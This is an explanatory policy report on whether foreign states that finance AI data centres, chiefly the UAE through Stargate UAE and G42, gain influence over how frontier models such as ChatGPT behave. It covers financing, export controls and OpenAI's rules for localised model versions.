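# Foreign funding of AI data centres and influence over how frontier models behave

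## How data centres are paid for and how a model's character is set

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build these models. Building and running them takes compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to power them. Most developers cannot cover the cost from their own earnings, so they seek outside money, some of which now comes from foreign states. Some states invest through a state-owned investment fund, known as a sovereign fund, such as Singapore's GIC or Qatar's QIA. Others supply land and power, or sign up as large buyers.

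Each model also has a character, meaning the values, manner and limits it shows in its answers and actions. One model may freely discuss a border dispute that another declines to discuss, or may treat a government's account of a protest as one version among several rather than as fact. People in most countries ask the same few models their questions, so governments have a reason to care about the answers. Does a state that pays for a model's compute also gain a say over its character, meaning a right or a practical power to change it, veto it or at least be consulted on it?

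### Why developers need outside money

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the filing gives an unusually clear view of its costs. Compute is its largest operating cost. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

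The commitments for later years are far larger. The October filing put them at between $542 billion and $567 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment raised them to $895.4 billion, and gives third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion. Another amendment, on 10 November, raised the figure to $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, while four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, so it won't necessarily miss these payments, but it has no surplus to buy whole data centres outright.

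Even the richest technology companies are turning to outside finance. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projected total for 2026 is $800 billion or more, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies are therefore leasing more, forming joint ventures and borrowing from private lenders, so the firm that uses the chips is increasingly not the one that owns them.

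Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement in detail. A single-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors to buy racks of Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and gradually pays off the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders covered by that promise are also repaid first, and most of them get 5.75% interest, while those with neither protection get 8.5%. Separate companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion more to construct the buildings on five sites.

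A sovereign fund could enter a chain like this as a lender, an owner of the building or a shareholder in the developer. In Epoch AI's example, the collateral consists of racks and buildings, so a lender who forecloses would acquire the chips but not Claude.

Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the near-term limit on compute. If that is right, a developer can replace a fund that offers only money, though perhaps at a higher rate. A site with a large power connection, finished permits and a builder ready to start is harder to replace. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise ranks reliable power, transmission capacity and suitable land beside chips and models as conditions for growth. A funder that controls electricity therefore probably has more leverage (the power to win a concession by threatening to withhold something hard to replace) than one that provides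 only money.

### What a gigawatt site contains

The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of a 200 MW campus. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power, leaving about 167 MW for roughly 1,170 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 Nvidia AI chips. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the facility $2.2 billion and the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion. A gigawatt campus is five times as large, so it would have nearly 6,000 racks, cost about $41 billion and use as much electricity as 850,000 average American households.

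Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt, but counts only the servers' power in that gigawatt. On both estimates, about two-thirds of the money goes into computing hardware, which has a much shorter life than the building, so the yearly cost depends heavily on how long the hardware stays useful. For a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment, Epoch AI puts the cost at $8.5 billion a year, including capital. This rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A deal for "a data centre" may include the chips, which make up most of the value, or only the shell around them.

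Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* defines an AI data centre as a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. A model is essentially a huge file of numbers, called weights. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text, compare the model's predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. When the model is run for users, which engineers call inference, the chips load a copy of the finished file and calculate an answer to each question piece by piece, without changing the weights.

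A model's location therefore does not set its character. The same weights with the same instructions behave the same way in Texas and in Abu Dhabi. Someone with physical control of a site could cut the power or try to steal the weights, and theft is a serious security risk, but neither act would change the answers that the developer's own service gives to everyone else. Hosting a training run also gives no control over what the model learns, because the developer's staff choose the data and send the instructions.

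### The four positions a funder can hold

A foreign funder can be a developer's landlord, shareholder, customer or host state, and some states are several of these at once.

A landlord owns the building, and sometimes the chips, and rents them to the developer. It can withhold the next lease or the next phase of construction and, where the contract allows an early exit, take back capacity the developer is already using. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under agreements that run to May 2029, but either party can end them on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). SpaceX is an American company and a competitor of Anthropic, but a foreign sovereign fund with the same clause in its lease would have the same power.

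A shareholder owns part of the developer. It can decline to invest more when the developer next raises money, and it can withhold its vote if its shares have voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), for example, describes a class of stock, held mainly by business partners, that has no voting rights except where the law requires them.

A customer pays to use the model. A government can withhold its own spending and may be able to steer schools, hospitals and state companies towards a rival.

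The host state is the state where the data centre stands and whose law applies there. It can withhold permits, grid power and permission to operate. Its legal power can reach further than any contract, because it can pass a law that the developer never agreed to. But the most expensive part of the site is the chips, and advanced American chips can leave the United States only under Washington's rules, often with an export licence (a government's permission to send controlled goods abroad). *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) argues that when a country buys American technology, the chips, frontier models and cloud systems remain of US origin or under US control, even if a local company builds and operates the facility. A host state that shuts down a site in protest at a model's answers therefore puts its own future supply of American technology at risk.

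None of these positions gives a funder direct control over the model. To influence the model's character, a funder would have to use what it can withhold to secure an agreement about one of the things that shape that character.

### Where a model's character comes from

Training text is the earliest influence on a model's character. Developers collect it from the web, books, computer code and licensed archives, and they decide what to leave out. A model gets its languages, its facts and many of its assumptions from this text. A state can contribute text without a data centre. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iceland traded high-quality national data for access to OpenAI's models, in a partnership to preserve its language. Such data can make a model better at Icelandic, but it is a poor way to install a political view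 because one country's text is a tiny share of the whole.

Post-training shapes most of a model's character. After the first, general stage of training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on scores that reward some answers over others. The model learns, for example, to refuse a request for help with a bomb or to give several sides of a contested question. The developer's own researchers control this stage, though not completely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that training can teach unintended behaviour, and that a model can give the right answers in training and still act differently in new situations. A government that somehow won a clause about post-training would therefore get the developer's best efforts rather than a guaranteed result.

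Developers set out how they want their models to behave in a governing document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Feedback from outsiders has led to many changes, but only the company can approve them. The departments involved include global affairs, which deals with governments. A state that funds data centres could therefore make its wishes known to the drafters through ordinary conversation, without any contractual right and with little trace outside the company. OpenAI gives no sign that any state has done this.

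A change to the Spec takes time to affect a model, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to about three months ahead, and training may lag behind it.

The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, and has pledged never to use these messages in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose. A ministry that buys access to the model and builds its own assistant writes its own system prompt. OpenAI gives its own hard rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the business or agency that builds on the model, and then the user's. Within the hard rules, the builder can set tone, format and even point of view, and explicit instructions can override the defaults on truthfulness and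 objectivity. A government that pays for access can therefore already steer its own assistant a long way without funding a data centre.

Output filters are programs, separate from the model, that check a question or a draft answer and block it if it matches a forbidden category. The operator of the service, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a local partner, also controls these filters. A filter can remove a subject from a service without changing the model.

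Prompts and filters take the least work to change, and they are also the easiest to change for one country alone. An engineer can alter either in an afternoon. Training text and post-training normally shape a single set of weights, which the developer then offers almost everywhere.

### Global model, localised version and access

The global model is the version a developer offers in most countries. A localised version adapts it to one country's language, law or government, sometimes through extra training and sometimes only through a prompt and filters. An access commitment is a promise that a state or its users will be able to use a given class of model on stated terms. Announcements of data-centre deals often fail to distinguish between the three.

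Suppose a state's fund pays for an AI developer's new data centre, and a teacher in that state asks the developer's model, "Why did the port workers strike last year, and did the police act lawfully?" An ordinary answer would include the union's complaints, the ministry's account and a court ruling against the police.

If the state has won a change to the global model, the developer has trained it to treat official accounts of police conduct as settled. The teacher gets the ministry's version both at home and on holiday in Lisbon, and so does a student in Chile who asks the same question.

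If the state has negotiated a localised version of the model, a prompt or filter makes it give users in that country the ministry's account or a polite refusal. The teacher can still read about the court ruling when using the standard service in Lisbon.

An access commitment alone does not change the model's answer. The state has paid for the user to get an answer when capacity is short, or to use the newest model when the developer has released it in only some countries.

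The consequences for the developer differ just as widely. A politically slanted global model would annoy customers everywhere, and researchers in any country could test for the slant. A slanted local version harms the developer less and attracts less notice, though its users may have no other version to compare it with. An access commitment uses up capacity but doesn't change the model's character.

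However, a developer that has to satisfy a strict rule in one large market may apply it everywhere, because one version of a model is simpler to maintain than twenty. Lawyers call a well-known case of this the Brussels effect, and *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, as an example. It is doubtful that a data-centre investor could cause something similar, because the Brussels effect depends on the size of a market, and most of the states that now fund compute are wealthy but have relatively few users.

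### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Many of these deals are called "sovereign AI", but the term doesn't establish which of the three a state has bought. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed what companies sell under that name and found everything from full national ownership of the technology to a foreign company's service that stores data locally. Four of the five large companies in the survey (Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business) have given money to the Stanford institute that published it, though the brief is critical of all of them.

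Nvidia comes closest to promising ownership. It offers a complete "AI factory", with chips, software and freely downloadable models that a country can train on its own data. The cloud companies sell varying degrees of control over where data is stored and who can read it. In France, for instance, a company with a French majority owner runs a cloud on Google's technology to keep data out of reach of American legal demands. OpenAI sells access to models that its partners can adapt to local languages and needs, but the partners can't retrain them independently or inspect the underlying system. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such country initiatives in June 2026, about half of them linked to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. None of the offers they describe includes a say over a global model.

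Governments use the phrase just as loosely. India's technology ministry, quoted by Chavez, defines it as a nation's ability to develop and manage AI independently. The White House uses it more narrowly, to mean that partner countries decide how to configure and govern American systems on their own soil. As of February 2026, it had not guaranteed that partners would keep access to the most advanced American AI if export licences or policy changed, so a country could have a "sovereign" data centre without a firm commitment of access.

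Tanner and colleagues judge that complete independence is out of reach for almost everyone, because minerals, chips, networks and models come from a few places that no single state controls. A government that mainly wants to decide how a model talks to its citizens can settle for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. The government can inspect, retrain and run such a model without asking the developer. It would still need chips and usually a cloud, and most countries get both from abroad.

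## Stargate UAE: who builds, owns, operates and licenses the campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is importing American chips and cloud services on a very large scale and hosting them domestically. In May 2025, its president and President Trump unveiled plans for a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will be the largest AI campus outside the United States. OpenAI joined a week later, and its *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1 GW cluster on the campus, with the first 200 MW due to open in 2026.

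Stargate UAE accounts for 1 GW of the planned 5 GW campus, and its first phase is 200 MW. Press reports sometimes mix up these figures. OpenAI has announced no role in the other 4 GW. *From Oil to AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, on "deep discussions" with other large American cloud companies about that capacity.

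G42 leads the whole project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, so it is closely tied to the state, though it is not a ministry or sovereign fund.

### Land, power and buildings

The original plan put the campus on 10 square miles, with electricity from nuclear, solar and gas plants. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Control of this land and power is the physical basis of any leverage the UAE has over the companies on the site.

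Khazna Data Centers, a subsidiary of G42, is constructing the buildings. G42 pays for them, while OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate the data centre, according to G42's account in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). In April 2025, Khazna raised money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that also holds shares in AI developers, and from the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Both became minority shareholders, as Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* reports.

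G42 is therefore the landlord and the UAE is the host state, but one man has great influence over both. If OpenAI fell out with G42 over the lease, it could soon be in a dispute with the government that supplies the electricity.

### Who owns the chips

The public documents don't establish who will own the chips in Stargate UAE, but the project's reported cost probably includes much of the hardware. Reuters put the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for an American campus, buildings and power equipment cost only about $13 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI, which follows the site with satellite images, projects a total of $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW.

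G42 probably owns at least some of the chips in the first phase. It has American permission to import them in its own name, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online. Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reports that the UAE's embassy in Washington has since announced that a first batch has arrived, without disclosing the type of chip.

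If G42 owns the chips, it could rent them to another customer when OpenAI's contract ends. That would put it in a stronger position than a landlord who owns only the buildings, though it would still need US approval for replacement chips.

### Operation and customers

OpenAI lists Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners but does not say what each will pay or deliver. Cisco makes networking equipment, and SoftBank is a Japanese investment group that set up the original American Stargate venture with OpenAI and Oracle.

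For the model itself, the operator's role matters more than any of these, because whoever runs the machines decides what software they carry and who can log in. OpenAI's published security principles for partnerships with foreign governments reserve this control to the company. On access to its systems and models, OpenAI writes that "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." It promises protections built into the hardware, checks on personnel and defences against insiders. It also reviews the risks of each new model before deployment, and acknowledges that some advanced models may be too risky for some locations. OpenAI might therefore decline to run its most capable model in G42's data centre, even after the centre is finished.

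These principles are OpenAI's own policy, which it can revise, and G42 has no evident means of enforcing them. They protect the weights from theft or tampering, but they would not prevent an Emirati official from asking OpenAI to change a model, or OpenAI from agreeing.

The campus is intended to serve customers well beyond the UAE. The Department of Commerce states that the two governments reserve its computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. From Abu Dhabi, these companies could serve users within about 2,000 miles, an area that contains nearly half the world's population. A person in India or Kenya might get an answer computed in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati law about content produced on Emirati soil could in principle apply to that answer. OpenAI could respond by sending the question to a data centre elsewhere, but the reply would be slightly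 slower and OpenAI would lose some capacity.

### What the UAE pays and what it gets

The UAE has agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States as well as in the campus in the UAE. OpenAI calls this arrangement "dual investments". Its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries, includes similar commitments by partner states to help expand Stargate in America. The purpose is partly political. One of OpenAI's stated principles is to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States, and an American government can more easily defend sending chips abroad if the buyer also pays for capacity in America.

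OpenAI has not given a figure for the American half or named the Emirati investor. Its announcement mentions an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that pledge covers the whole economy, not just data centres. An investor in an American site would own property there under American law, but the site would not rely on power from the UAE that could be withheld.

In return, the public documents give the Emirati side:

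- the campus itself, which G42 builds and leases out, and a position as the region's supplier of AI computing;
- access to American chips, on conditions that Washington sets;
- help from OpenAI in using its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport;
- a promise that the UAE will be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide".

News stories in 2025 reported the last of these as a free subscription to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the service, for every resident. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog was vaguer, reporting that OpenAI said an enhanced ChatGPT would be free across the country. OpenAI's own announcement promises only that people across the country will have "the ability to access OpenAI's technology", and residents could already use the basic ChatGPT without paying. The announcement does not mention ChatGPT Plus, a price or a free subscription, so the free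 subscription is not part of the published terms.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished one-gigawatt project could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. This is a supplier's estimate of capacity, and OpenAI did not commit to providing that access in its announcement.

### How Washington's conditions grew

A deal between Microsoft and G42 set the pattern for Stargate UAE a year earlier. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, after G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. G42 also moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. The American and Emirati governments backed the deal with what Microsoft called a first-of-its-kind binding agreement, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft also obtained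 the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

An American shareholder thus gained a board seat in an Emirati company and the right to audit it. Of all the terms in these arrangements, the audit right is the closest to a contractual power over behaviour, and it covers how the Emirati customer uses the technology.

The two governments extended this approach in May 2025 with a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the Department of Commerce's summary, the UAE committed to strict measures against the diversion of chips to unauthorised users, and both governments promised to improve identity checks on anyone who rents the computing power. Reuters reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

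The framework did not itself supply any chips. The US government gave G42 its first large approval in November 2025, for 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems. If that number counts single chips, they would fill roughly two-fifths of a 200 MW campus of the kind Van Nieuwerburgh describes. The wider partnership allows for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, which by the same arithmetic would equip a little over 1 GW. At that maximum rate, supplying chips for the full 5 GW would take about four years, and Washington could slow the supply at any point.

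G42 also accepted monitoring. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, told Congress that G42 would set up a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. A few weeks later the State Department said, more cautiously, that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system, and it reaffirmed the UAE's access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

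In July 2026 the Department of Commerce loosened the rules considerably. The text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and lets approved recipients there import advanced AI chips without an individual export licence. They fall into three groups:

| Recipient | Permission for AI chips | Limit |
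|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | No licence needed | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | No end date |

Everyone else in the UAE must still apply. A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the approved list, and separate bans on dangerous users and uses remain in force. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026), even MGX is not on the list, though the Commerce Department intends to look favourably on its applications.

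The expiry date gives Washington its strongest hold over G42. The rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarises. Another option would be to form a new US-based company. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has announced a decision. If a sale went ahead, American companies would own most of Stargate UAE's landlord, and the Emirati state would keep only the powers of a host government and a minority shareholder.

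OpenAI and Oracle, by contrast, can import chips for their own use in the UAE without an end date. If G42 lost its permission, the tenants could in principle bring in the hardware themselves.

Washington has also begun to regulate who uses such data centres remotely. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China. A landlord in Abu Dhabi that replaced OpenAI with a Chinese tenant would risk its supply of chips.

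### Whether any clause touches model behaviour

There is no clause about a model's values or answers in OpenAI's announcement, its security principles, the Department of Commerce's account of the framework or the July 2026 rule. The rule covers goods and who may receive them, while the security principles cover who can access the models. OpenAI's announcement comes closest when it describes its programme as "rooted in democratic values". That phrase fits poorly with the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, and doesn't oblige either party to do anything about a model's character.

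These documents grant no say over how the models behave, but other agreements might. Leases, operating agreements and service contracts are normally confidential, and any of them could contain a clause on model behaviour. The parties would have good reason to keep such a clause quiet, since OpenAI's other customers would object to a foreign government influencing the global model. The parties could also have an informal understanding without a written clause.

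In every published or reported round of bargaining, the UAE asked for chips in exchange for investment, distance from China and openness to inspection. The Emirati version of ChatGPT is a separate project, and a government that can obtain a localised version has less need to bargain for changes to the global one. A secret clause about the global model is possible but seems unlikely given this evidence.

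### How much OpenAI depends on the site

The campus owner's leverage over OpenAI depends on how much OpenAI needs the campus. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had commitments for about 30 GW of computing capacity. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would be about 3% of that total, and the first 200 MW less than 1%. OpenAI's plans may have changed since then. If they shrank to 10 GW, the shares would be 10% and 2%. These shares assume that OpenAI uses the entire cluster, and it will use less if Oracle or G42 sells some of the capacity to other customers.

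A small share can still matter when computing power is scarce. If the site closed suddenly, OpenAI would have to move the work to other data centres, and some users in the region might face slower service. But OpenAI would have little reason to alter its global model to keep the site if it could complete 97% of its planned expansion elsewhere.

Construction is also at an early stage. In October 2025 G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). By that December more than 5,000 people were working on the site, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for the first phase (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). The project missed that target. In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two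 buildings for the first 200 MW and that the facility was entering commissioning, when engineers test the systems before normal service. It was also assembling workers and equipment for the next phase (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (9 December 2026) also reports the start of commissioning. The 300 MW in its headline includes a separate 100 MW facility in the emirate of Ajman.

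So the first phase was built but not yet in full service at that date. Based on images from November 2025, Epoch AI projects that the whole gigawatt will be running by the start of 2028. The images showed no clear sign of work on the remaining buildings, and the projection assumes they will go up about as fast as the first two.

### Iran's threat and the plan to spread the campus

War has made the site less attractive to tenants. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

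Iran's armed forces then threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April they released a video with a map that purported to show the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war.

The UAE has been reconsidering the design as a result, six people told Reuters for the report in The Straits Times. Four of them said the single 5 GW campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Other proposals included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection.

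G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details. OpenAI reported good progress. Neither statement confirms or rules out the dispersal. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or how much the changes would cost.

The danger of missile strikes weakens the UAE's bargaining position because it gives OpenAI a reason to keep spare capacity elsewhere, whatever the landlord does, and that capacity would also help it in a dispute over the lease. Spreading the computing across several sites would restore some of the project's value by making it safer, but it would lose the advantage of one huge campus with a single power supply.

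### The agreements of November 2026

Abu Dhabi has meanwhile strengthened its ties with OpenAI in other ways. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman signed four agreements there on 2 November 2026, for uses ranging from government permits to Mubadala's investments. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, attended the ceremony, according to the state news agency's account in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

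ADNOC, the emirate's oil company, announced its own multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 during the visit. It expects to be the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, a product for running AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The upper figure matches the reported cost of all of Stargate UAE, though the Gulf funds would presumably supply only part of the round.

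These deals probably matter more to OpenAI than the building does. Abu Dhabi would be a landlord, a host state, a large customer and perhaps a significant investor, and could use all four roles together in a negotiation. An official who wanted a model's answers changed could bring it up in the same month as a funding decision, without writing a threat into any contract. Reports of the talks don't mention any such request. The Emirati side also becomes more dependent, because a ministry or oil company that builds its daily work around OpenAI's models will find it costly to switch suppliers.

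### Influence in the other direction

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued that influence may run from the United States to the Gulf rather than the reverse. G42's history strongly supports this argument. To obtain American technology, the company gave up its Huawei equipment, accepted an American board member and audits, and agreed to a monitoring system for Washington's benefit. It is now reportedly considering American majority ownership. By contrast, there is no public record of OpenAI changing its global model for the UAE.

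The dependence is also unequal. OpenAI can build elsewhere, but G42 has no comparable source of the chips its campus needs, and it gave up its main alternative when it cut ties with China. American companies would operate the site even if Emirati investors paid for all of it.

But the UAE has won large concessions too. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee compiled a list, which includes a fast-track programme for foreign investors and the withdrawal of a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's supply of chips. They say the withdrawal allowed the UAE to receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before. However, Washington had never enforced the rule and withdrew it for every country, so the July 2026 upgrade is better evidence of a concession to the UAE. The Department of Commerce justified the upgrade partly by the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, and Sheikh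 Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began. Military cooperation and promises of investment gave the UAE bargaining power that a data centre could not have given it.

Democrats at the February hearing also pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. The chip approvals followed months later. Helberg rejected any connection, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The Next Web notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

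CSET's argument therefore holds for control of the technology, but only in part for relations between the two governments. Washington used its power over chips to keep China out and to see who uses the machines, but the published conditions do not restrict how Emirati agencies may use AI on their own citizens or require a model in the UAE to discuss politics as freely as it does in the United States. American officials could have tried to attach such terms, and they had more leverage than the UAE has ever had over OpenAI.

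## The UAE version of ChatGPT: what a partner government can change

OpenAI has its own rules about how far it will adapt a model to one country, and a project with G42 in the UAE shows how much those rules allow. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published by the news site Semafor on 6 February, that the two companies were building a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and restrictions on speech.

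OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the new version was for the UAE government's use. People he doesn't name expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and thought it might come with content restrictions, though the details were still unsettled. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Albergotti does not report that OpenAI agreed to this.

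OpenAI also plans to keep offering its global ChatGPT to people in the UAE. It would work much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI has made different promises about this public product than about the one for the government.

### What has happened since

Ten months later, there is no public sign that the government version has launched or been cancelled. Meanwhile, OpenAI's work for Emirati officials has grown. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior Abu Dhabi official says the emirate's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, around the time of Albergotti's report. The two projects may be connected, but Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates, and Albergotti described a version for the national government.

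The agreements Abu Dhabi signed with OpenAI in November cover government services, energy, investment and education. The emirate launched a pilot alongside them in which AI helps check food imports and officials make the final decision, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). A tool like this needs good Arabic and knowledge of Emirati regulations, but it has little need to follow a political line.

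OpenAI already runs its models on machines inside the UAE for some organisations, an arrangement called "UAE inference residency". These organisations are falling behind other customers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's notices, shows that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October without support for UAE residency. OpenAI plans to retire the older GPT-5.6 Terra from two of its products on 23 December, but organisations with UAE residency will keep it for now. The restriction depends on where the model runs, so a user in Dubai whose employer accepts processing abroad can use the newer model. OpenAI has announced no difference in values between the models it runs inside the UAE and those it runs elsewhere.

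### OpenAI's rules for localisation

*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day as Albergotti's report, sets out the company's rules for adapting models to particular countries. Three red lines apply to every deployment, including those for foreign governments.

OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms, which it says include violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. This rules out some things an authoritarian government might want, such as a version of ChatGPT for tracking dissidents.

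OpenAI also will not allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. This red line matters most for a political slant, and it's also the vaguest. A chatbot that presented the monarchy's case to a million residents as neutral fact might well count as manipulation at scale, while a tool that helped a civil servant draft a speech in the government's voice probably wouldn't. OpenAI doesn't say where the line falls between these two cases, and it decides for itself whether a partner has crossed it.

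The remaining red line is a commitment to protect people's privacy when they use AI. It could matter to an official whose employer wants to read the conversations, but it does not affect the content of the answers.

OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT, including that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Someone who asks about an overdose, for instance, should presumably get usable advice even in a country where the drug is illegal.

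OpenAI also does not allow localisation to override the Model Spec's binding rules, including the rule that ChatGPT takes an objective point of view by default. A local version may differ in wording and manner, but OpenAI says the adaptation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

Finally, OpenAI promises to disclose what it changes. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It will also label any information that OpenAI adds.

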